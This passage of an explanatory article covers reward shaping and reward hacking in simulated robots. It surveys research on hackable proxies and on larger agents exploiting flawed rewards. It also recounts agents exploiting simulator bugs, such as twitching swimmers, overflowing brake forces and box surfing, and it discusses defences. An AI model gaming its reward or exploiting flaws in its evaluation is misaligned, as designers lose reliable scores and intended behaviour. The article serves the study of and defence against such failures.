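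These results are consistent with the theorem. Klassen notes that the theorem also covers imperfect policies, so a policy that falls 5 points short of the best with shaping also falls 5 points short without it. However, shaping can change which imperfect policy the robot has when training stops. Robots trained with neural networks rarely reach the optimum, so a designer still has to inspect the behaviour.

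A good potential resembles the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would collect from each state. If the designer knew this function and used it as Φ, the best action in any state would have a shaped reward of zero on average and every worse action a negative one, so the policy would only need to look one step ahead. Nobody knows the function in advance, but a rough estimate can help. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the algorithm's estimates of future reward at the potential's values. The potential is therefore like a first guess that training can correct, though a bad guess takes time to correct.

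For robots, the main practical benefit may be easier tuning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid and found that the potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to their weights. This fits the theorem, because multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change what the robot should do, unlike multiplying an ordinary term by ten. Recent walking rewards have a dozen or more terms to balance, so this could save a designer many training runs.

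Recent work also tries to obtain the potential without writing it by hand. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) combines a plain success reward for simulated robot arms with a potential that a neural network computes from camera images. The paper warns that the guarantee does not apply, because an image shows only part of the state. That seems too cautious if the network and camera stay fixed and the image depends only on the state, because the sum of the added rewards still telescopes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving the potential during training, relying on an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. An automatically produced potential may guide learning poorly, but it cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal if the success reward is correct and the potential is zero at the end of each episode.

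Popov and colleagues found a way to make success more common without adding any reward. They started attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so some began with the task almost finished. The arm had previously learned nothing from the sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks, but with these starting points it learned the task in every run. It did so within a million steps, about a tenth as many as it had needed with the full shaping reward. The method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task, and a designer may have neither for a new movement.

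## Why a higher score can mean worse behaviour

Good shaping helps a robot earn more reward, which is useful only if the reward is a good proxy for the intended task. A proxy can seem reliable for a long time and then fail, because the designer sees only the movements that training has produced so far.

Suppose a simulated robot has three ways of crossing a room. The proxy score reflects its forward speed, and the other score reflects how well the designer thinks each gait does the intended task:

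| Gait | Proxy score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 1 |
| Run | 2 | 1.5 |
| Slide on its back | 3 | 0 |

A short training run finds walking and then running. Both the proxy score and the intended score rise, so the designer reasonably concludes that the proxy works. A longer run, a larger network or a better algorithm then finds the slide, which raises the proxy score from 2 to 3 but lowers the intended score from 1.5 to 0. The formula is unchanged and still correctly ranks running above walking. The only difference is that the search can now reach more movements. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so getting the specification right can matter more as algorithms improve.

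### What makes a proxy hackable

A formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the proxy with a true reward, meaning a reward function that expresses the intended task exactly, even if nobody can write it down. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

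J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Here J is the average return of a policy. Changing from running to sliding meets both conditions. If the robot could only walk or run, the same proxy would be unhackable, so whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are considered.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2, scores 0. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth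 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

These simplifications are harmless only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues proved a much stricter result for the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random. A proxy is unhackable over this set only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

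When the robot can act randomly, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom can rise while the true return falls. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. If it instead cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, the proxy return rises to 0.6 and the true return falls to 0.6.

The general reason is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These visit counts are the policy's coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Its return is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. For any given reward function, the return therefore rises steadily in one direction across the space and stays constant at right angles to it.

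Suppose each policy is a point on a flat map, where the true return rises by 1 for each metre north and the proxy return rises by 1 for each metre north or east. A step of two metres east and one metre south raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a policy inside it always has room for a small step of this kind. Such a step is impossible only if both returns increase fastest in exactly the same direction. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping meet this condition.

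Restricting the policies helps only if it leaves gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues show that it is not enough to allow only policies close to the best proxy return, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both sets still have room for a step that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In a finite list of policies, such as the eight possible choices of rooms to clean, that step may not lead to another policy on the list. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list and any true reward, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without scoring them all the same.

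*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this proof by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, a return can rise in only one direction along the line, so two rewards either agree on every comparison or disagree on every one. The corrected theorem still shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer has written it.

The main theorem also does not show that training on an ordinary proxy will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since the harmful change in behaviour may be tiny or training may never reach it. Their definition treats the two rewards alike, so it also counts behaviour that is excellent by the true reward but poor by the proxy, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot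 tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The theorem's proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas the Hopper's angles and torques vary continuously. Experiments are needed to find out how often proxies fail in practice.

### More capable agents and lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments. Some proxies gave one consideration too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured speed on only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with a true reward not used in training. Their main measure of capability was neural network size, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending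 on the environment.

| Environment | What it simulates | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Cars on a highway, some driven by the policy | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID | Infections and restrictions in a population | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | An Atari video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose | Blood sugar in a patient with type 1 diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the four environments is a physics simulation of a robot. The traffic environment is physical only in that the policy sets the acceleration of cars with positions and speeds, and it has no joints or motor torques. The glucose environment models physical processes inside a patient's body. The COVID environment models a population and Riverraid is a game, so neither is physical in the sense that matters for a robot.

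A traffic case closely resembles the three gaits. The intended task was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded average speed. With small neural networks, the controlled cars merged from a ramp onto the highway and slightly slowed the traffic there. With larger ones, they stopped on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

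In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of them, so it is risky to judge a proxy by its past results.

Other ways of increasing capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement caused no problem as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

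Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between these proxies and the true rewards over 30 trial runs per policy, and found that hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive. Of the cases they checked, only average speed at the merge had a negative correlation. However, they had built the proxies to be flawed, so five failures in nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail.

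Greater capability can also narrow the gap. *SpecBench* (2026) compares AI coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some gap. The paper attributes this to stronger models being better at working out the intent behind a specification. A Hopper policy receives only eleven measurements and a reward, so it has no such specification to interpret.

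### Evidence from simulated robots

Better search has also produced abrupt changes in simulated robots. Skalse and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhang and others in which a cartwheeling gait for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, outscored all previous results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes two less dramatic failures in a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. One came from the reward for matching a commanded speed:

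reward = exp(−error² / 0.25)

This curve is flat where the error is zero, so a very slow drift loses almost no reward. A robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second when it should be standing still keeps 85 percent of the reward. A slight advantage to stepping forwards, such as easier balance, can therefore outweigh the lost reward. The trained robot crept forwards every time it was commanded to stand still.

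The other failure began when Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist for training on rough ground. The robot then kept its waist twisted 45 degrees, as far as the joint allowed, on every step. It earned an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 percent of attempts, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 percent for a corrected version. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the corrected version had a different reward formula, but the problem was not apparent in the training statistics. The results show that a bad posture can accompany good statistics, but they do not show that capability causes it, because Bora did not compare weaker and stronger training and all the results come from successive stages of one policy.

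*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers added a false bonus to the rewards of three MuJoCo robots. A robot arm, for example, received 50 points once it had stayed in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. A four-legged robot received a bonus when it moved forwards while hitting the ground hard, as if the impact had overloaded a sensor. Random movement was unlikely to trigger any of the bonuses, but with ordinary training the robots learned to collect them at the expense of the real task. The experiment doesn't measure how common such loopholes are, because the researchers planted them.

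Opryshko and colleagues also tested a filter on the experiences the program learns from. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program briefly trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using what it has already learned about reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. With the filter, the robots did about as well as robots trained on the true reward, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method needs some initial experience that is free of exploits. Opryshko and colleagues note that it would not stop the CoastRunners boat from circling if the program had already learned to count points for hitting targets as reward.

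### Staying close to a policy that already works

A more common remedy keeps the written reward but penalises the new policy for moving too far from a known, acceptable one, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the base policy in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated in the situations the base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. For example, if the base policy walks and sometimes runs, forward speed is a good proxy within that range of behaviour, and sliding counts as hacking because it is worse than what the robot did before.

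Their theorem gives a minimum for the change in true return:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute time among states and actions. It is 0 when they do so identically. As an example, consider only two situations, in which the robot is either on its back or not. If it spends 1 percent of its time on its back under the base policy and half under the new one, χ² is about 24.

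Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 1.8. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (1.8 − 1.6) / 0.6, or about 0.33. If χ² is 9, the minimum falls to −1, so the new policy may be worse than the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise its proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

Many systems compare only the actions that two policies would choose in the same state, which is easier to calculate. This can miss the problem, because small differences in action add up. In the glucose environment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each moment stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. These are the median true returns over five training runs, with the best penalty strength in each case:

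| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, staying close in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Staying close in states and actions prevented the collapse in all three environments. It recovered most of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but little of it in the COVID environment.

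The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that these results depend on using the true reward to choose the best setting, which a designer could not do in practice. They also found that the trained policies still visited some states the base policy never reached, because the network that estimates the difference between policies was trained too little. Their method trains a policy to do well under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It gives better worst-case results, but the designer still has to assume a correlation.

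Sometimes no penalty strength works. In four small grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues looked for a strength at which the policy trained on the true reward would score higher than both the starting policy and the hacking policy. They tried four versions of the calculation on ten training runs per world. In one world, no strength worked in any run under any version; any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

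A penalty for visiting unfamiliar states would also discourage a backflip, because a Hopper that only hops never has its torso upside down. Such a penalty is best suited to improving a movement the robot can already do.

### Reading the reward as evidence of intent

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from the designer rather than a known policy. A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it works in those. The paper therefore treats the reward as evidence about the intended task, reliable only for the situations the designer considered.

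The method starts with a set of candidate true rewards. For each candidate, it estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the actual formula:

probability of the formula ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns these values into a probability for each candidate. A candidate becomes more likely if the written formula would have produced behaviour that scores well under that candidate.

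Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map contained dirt and grass, but 5 percent of the test map was lava, which the designer had not thought about. Suppose three candidate rewards give lava a weight of −10, 0 or 10. All three lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written formula is no evidence for one over another. The robot plans cautiously by scoring each square by the worst plausible candidate, which is −10 for lava, so it goes round the lava.

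The same approach worked when two sensors gave matching readings during training but different readings on lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. A robot following the formula literally might head for the lava, but the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors registered as the target. In a harder version without a ready-made lava feature, the method still avoided lava more often than literal planning did, although it was less effective when the reward used a classifier's prediction of the terrain.

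A robot that avoids everything new also misses good discoveries, such as the unexpected pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers make simple, unsystematic mistakes. It also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which would take a lot of computation for a robot with many joints. In the version of the problem described in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the program must also know which formulas the designer could have chosen and how the robot would behave under each.

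The designer can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that combines these rewards into one. This approach made the designer's work easier and improved performance.

Inverse reward design is better suited to new environments than to stronger search. It assumes that the formula produces good behaviour in the training environment. In the example of the three gaits, this is true only until training finds the slide. If the method treated the slide as evidence of what the designer wanted, it would infer that the designer probably likes sliding. To avoid this, it would have to take into account that the designer had seen only walking and running when writing the formula.

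### When a surprise is an improvement

Both remedies discourage unfamiliar behaviour, but people use reinforcement learning partly to find solutions they have missed. Running would also have surprised a designer who had seen only walking, and it was better on both scores. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a pivotal move that astonished human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. They put this move at one end of a spectrum and the arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it at the other, and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

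A surprising solution is not necessarily a faulty one. Move 37 was surprising, but it was good because it helped AlphaGo win, and winning was the whole task. Forward speed is only part of what a designer wants from a walking robot, so the robot may gain speed while doing worse at everything else. A surprising solution deserves more trust when the reward covers more of the task. A high score is not reassuring by itself because it doesn't measure how much of the task the reward covers.

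In the glucose environment, whether a policy counts as misaligned depends on which reward the designer treats as the true one. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, from the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, so they counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. A policy that spends more to keep the patient healthier could therefore be a failure in one paper and a success in the other. The COVID result is open to the same doubt, because the larger networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They did worse on the true reward because it also included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see the need for them.

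Automatic checks have trouble with this distinction too. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. Each detector did poorly on at least one of five tasks, where it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a better detector would measure only how far a policy differs from the trusted one, and a useful invention differs too. To tell a useful invention from a problematic policy, the designer has to watch the behaviour or measure something the reward leaves out, such as commute time in the traffic example.

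After rejecting a solution, the designer still has to find what caused it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the training environment, while noting that the boundary is fuzzy. The designer should change the reward if the robot slides on its back because the formula counts only speed, but fix the simulator if the robot slides because the simulated floor has far too little friction.

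## Movements that exploit errors in the simulator

Some simulator errors come from the way the software calculates motion, and no setting removes them entirely, whereas a wrong value for floor friction can simply be corrected. Most of these calculation errors are too small to notice in an ordinary movement. But training compares millions of movements and keeps those that score best, so a movement that happens to gain speed or height from a small error has an advantage.

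### How a simulator can create energy

Real objects move continuously, while a simulator calculates their positions only at separate moments. The simplest way to get from one moment to the next is the explicit Euler method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their current values for the whole step:

new position = position + Δt × velocity

new velocity = velocity + Δt × acceleration

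Without friction, a 1-kilogram weight on a spring has an acceleration of −ω²x, where x is the stretch of the spring and ω (omega) sets how fast the weight oscillates. In this example, ω is 20, which gives about three swings a second, and the length of the step, Δt, is 0.01 seconds.

The spring holds 2 joules when stretched by 10 centimetres. During the first step after its release, the weight reaches a speed of 0.4 metres per second, which gives it 0.08 joules of kinetic energy. But the method uses the old velocity, which was zero, to update the weight's position, so the weight stays where it was and the spring still holds 2 joules. The total is now 2.08 joules, although nothing has supplied the extra energy.

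This happens at every step. The energy is ½v² + ½ω²x², where v is the velocity. Putting the two update rules into this formula gives

½(v − Δtω²x)² + ½ω²(x + Δtv)² = (1 + ω²Δt²) × (½v² + ½ω²x²)

because the terms containing x times v cancel. With these numbers the energy grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, or about 50-fold in 100 steps, which is one second of simulated time.

Modern engines use better methods. The default in MuJoCo, like the method in Bullet, is a form of semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. The Hopper's model file selects fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which combines four estimates of the motion within each step. For the same spring, starting with an energy of 1, the methods compare as follows:

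| Method | Step (seconds) | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.01 | 50.5 |
| Explicit Euler | 0.005 | 7.3 |
| Explicit Euler | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.01 | between 0.91 and 1.11 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Methods that simulate motion in fixed time steps work well when forces change smoothly, but the force on a foot changes abruptly when it lands. A foot moving at 5 metres per second travels a centimetre in one of the Hopper's 0.002-second steps, so it may already be a centimetre below the floor when the simulator first registers the contact. If the floor then pushes back like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a 1-kilogram body gains 0.5 joules on the way out that it did not lose on the way in, enough to lift it 5 centimetres. Damping in the contact absorbs some of this energy. MuJoCo also softens friction,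 which can let a foot creep across the floor when it should stay still.

A number can also grow too large for a computer to store. A whole number stored in 32 bits can reach about 4.3 billion, and adding one to the maximum returns it to zero. Simulators usually use floating-point numbers, which can go much higher, but beyond their limit they become "infinity", and dividing an ordinary number by infinity gives zero.

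### Exploits that researchers have recorded

Many of the known cases come from digital evolution, which copies and randomly alters the candidates that score best instead of adjusting a single policy. The score, called fitness, serves as the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 stories, most told by the researchers involved. The stories are a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so they show what can happen but not how often.

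In 1994, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. He selected swimmers for speed. His first simulator used the explicit Euler method, and some creatures gained energy from its errors by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. This fits the method's behaviour on a simulated spring, where the error grows with the square of the frequency of oscillation. When Sims rewarded jumping, creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims corrected the faults and adopted an integrator that adjusts its time step according to its estimated error. After that, most of the swimmers that evolved paddled or wagged their tails.

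Soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and others exploited a simulator error to gain energy from the floor. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots that moved best had shrunk to a few cells, and during the long time steps their lowest cells sank into the ground undetected. The force that pushed the cells out again made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along. The researchers increased the damping, set a minimum size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps. In *NERO*, a video game in which players train robots, a bug in the game's engine let the robots wiggle up vertical walls that they were supposed to walk around.

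*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes evolving software to stop a landing aircraft, a case that involved no strange movement. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the software sets a new brake pressure for every 10 metres that run out. Each candidate program receives penalties for stopping the aircraft in the wrong place, putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or tape, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or exceeding the aircraft's structural limit, so a perfect program would score zero.

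Lehman, Feldt and colleagues report that programs for braking an aircraft earned near-perfect scores almost at once. The programs braked so hard that the calculated force became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the scoring treated a force that would have wrecked the aircraft as no force at all.

Feldt does not mention the overflow in the 1998 paper, so the evidence for it is the later account. Feldt does warn there that the evaluation software must be free from errors, because it is a "single point of failure". The 80 programs reported in the paper failed an average of 13 percent of 10,000 simulated landings, and the best failed 392, which suggests that the loophole was no longer available.

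The walker that hooked its legs together is less well documented. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind take the example from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet. The robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it locked its legs together and slid along the ground. The researchers class this as exploiting a simulator bug but do not identify the error in the calculation. The reward evidently gave more weight to forward progress than to how the robot moved, so it may be part of the problem.

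In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. By about 110 million games, the hiders had learned to build forts and lock the ramps at the edge of the play area, where the seekers could not use them to climb in. The researchers expected the progression to end there, but after 380 million games seekers were climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box and riding it to the fort.

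This "box surfing" resulted from the environment's rule for movement, not from a numerical error. The agents moved by applying a force to themselves that had no opposite reaction, and they could do this whether or not they were on the ground. An agent that held a box beneath it therefore took the box along. A person standing on a box cannot drive it along by pushing on it, because the push on the box and the reaction on the person cancel. MuJoCo calculated the result of the rule correctly, and a shorter time step would have made no difference.

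Other tricks did involve the physics engine. According to a list of the team's findings on Packt Hub, a technology site, hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders also took a box and ran away with it endlessly. This needed no fault in the physics, and the researchers dealt with it by subtracting 10 from the reward of agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

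### Whether to blame the reward or the simulator

When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, some creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and a few somersaulted to keep moving. This would have happened even in a perfect simulator, because the falls were physically realistic. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. The twitching swimmers, however, relied on free energy from a simulator error, and speed was a reasonable measure of swimming once that error was corrected. Lehman and colleagues therefore class the falling creatures under badly chosen fitness functions and the swimmers under bugs that evolution exposes.

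Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification gaming because they treat the training environment as part of the task specification. They see the bug as only a symptom of a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumes something false about the environment and a policy can exploit the error. They compare the sliding walker with a system for directing real traffic, whose designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently capable system might find some. Designers are likely to make such assumptions without realizing it, so moving from a simulator to the real world does not remove the problem.

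A reader of their post asked them why anything else would matter if a reward captured what people meant by the task. They replied that designers would still have to implement that reward using correct assumptions about the environment. In the aircraft example, Feldt's penalties described a safe landing quite well, but they were calculated from a wrong force value. Even a reward that matched the designer's wishes exactly would have given those landings a good score if it had used the same value. The formal definition of hackability does not cover this problem, since it compares two rewards within one environment.

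In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) say that simulator exploits usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system, which makes them a problem for engineers. They worry more about faults that emerge slowly or only at large scale, such as recommendation systems promoting extremist content because it keeps some users engaged.

For robots, Rudner and Toner seem mostly right. A policy that relies on false physics loses its advantage on a real floor, so the likely result is wasted training or a damaged machine. Krakovna and colleagues' argument is stronger for a system that learns in the environment where people use it, because an exploit that works there keeps working. But calling these failures "obvious" is too strong even for simulators. People suspected the aircraft programs only because they scored too well too early, and an error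 that made a robot 3 percent faster would probably go unnoticed.

Even the people who build an environment are not always sure whether a behaviour is a strategy or an exploit. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but also list it among the exploits of small simulator inaccuracies that they would like future environments to avoid. They did not change the movement rule that allowed it, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes before building a fort.

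### Defences and what they miss

Fixing simulator errors as they appear can go on for a long time. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy formula that physicists had carefully checked. The search put every atom at the same point. After this was ruled out, the next search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. More accurate simulation also takes longer, since halving the time step roughly doubles the computation.

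To make simulator errors harder to exploit, roboticists often vary the physics at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. Each simulated copy of the robot gets slightly different properties, such as its mass, the friction under its feet or the strength of its motors, and one policy has to control them all. Suppose a sliding trick gains 10 points when friction is within a narrow range and loses 5 points otherwise. In a single simulator with friction in that range, the trick always gains 10 points. If only a fifth of the copies have that friction, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so training favours a policy that doesn't use it. A policy that can detect the friction from the robot's movements may still learn to slide when friction is in that range.

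Random variation does not fix errors shared by every copy of the simulator, and the copies normally use the same integrator, contact model and rules of movement. Baker and colleagues varied the number of boxes and the layout of boxes, ramps and walls from game to game, but an agent could push itself through the air in every game. Agents developed fewer of the six strategies when the games varied less. Wide variation also has a drawback, because a policy that must cope with very slippery floors may walk too cautiously on ordinary ones.

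Penalties for effort and contact force discourage violent movements. They work less well when a robot gains energy from a simulator error, because the motors do not supply that energy. A robot that gains half a joule from the floor at each step needs less effort than one that walks without this extra energy, so an effort penalty may even favour the exploit. A force penalty also works only if the simulator calculates the force correctly. Three of Feldt's four scoring criteria concerned forces or deceleration, and the overflow made all three ineffective.

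A more direct check is to compare the change in a body's total energy with the work its motors have done. If the energy rises by more than that work, the excess came from the simulator, and the designer can flag that part of the movement. This check would expose the twitching swimmers, but it would miss the box surfers if the designer counted the force that moved them as legitimate work.

Another precaution is to train a policy in one simulator and replay it in a second, where a movement that depends on a peculiarity of the first engine should fail. A simpler test is to replay the policy in the same engine with a shorter time step, which can work because it reduces the integration error. For the spring under explicit Euler, halving the step cuts a 50-fold gain in energy to about sevenfold. Replaying in a second simulator can miss errors in the robot model, such as a wrong mass or missing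 friction in a joint, if both simulators use the same model. The second simulator may also have faults of its own, so if a policy fails there, the designer still has to work out which simulator was wrong. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's work with off-the-shelf physics engines in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, and used the exercise partly to point out the engines' deficiencies.

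Tests on real hardware show whether a movement is physically possible, and they also reveal ordinary inaccuracies in the simulation. Stanford's helicopter, for instance, oscillated during a flip in real flight. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more successful transfer from simulation to hardware. The company trained its Figure 02 humanoid on years of simulated experience in a few hours, using thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties. These robots encountered varied terrain, changes in motor behaviour, trips, slips and shoves. The reward encouraged the policy to imitate recorded human walking, match the desired speed, use little power and withstand disturbances. On the real robot, a separate controller corrected the joint torques at least about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors.

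Ten real robots then walked using the same neural network, without further training or adjustment. This shows that the walk did not depend on a large error in the simulator. It is weak evidence of reliability, because Figure AI gives no distances or fall rates. Even if each robot had completed one trial without falling, that would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The company also used several precautions at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

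Designers can avoid the simulator altogether by testing controllers on the actual machine. *Real-time evolution of an embedded controller for an autonomous helicopter* describes scoring every candidate this way. The best candidates survived unchanged from one generation to the next, which in a perfectly repeatable simulator would keep the top score from ever falling, but on the real system fitness did not rise steadily. Designers using this approach have to repeat trials to tell a better controller from a lucky one, and each repetition takes time and puts the machine at risk.

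## Revising a reward by trial and error

Once designers know why a robot moved badly, they change the reward or the simulator and train again. Most rewards go through several rounds in which the designer proposes a formula, trains a policy on it, watches what the policy does and revises the formula. Researchers call this loop iterative reward design and often shorten it to IRD, which also stands for inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

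Each round of revision requires at least one training run, but a designer can find some faults before training by doing a little arithmetic on the reward formula.

### Checks that need no training

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and developed eight checks for reward functions. One check uses comparisons, because people find it hard to score behaviour consistently but can often say which of two attempts is better. The designer picks two attempts, one clearly better than the other, and calculates whether the better one gets the higher return. The paper compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Both returns could be estimated for nine published rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

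The same check works for a walking robot. Suppose a two-legged robot has the Hopper's reward, roughly 1 per step plus forward speed, and the same eight-second episodes of 1,000 steps. The designer can score these four attempts without training anything:

| Attempt | Reward per step | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1.5 metres per second | 2.5 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Moves at the same speed, dragging one foot | 2.5 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
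| Walks, then falls halfway through | 2.5 | 500 | 1,250 |
| Stands still | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

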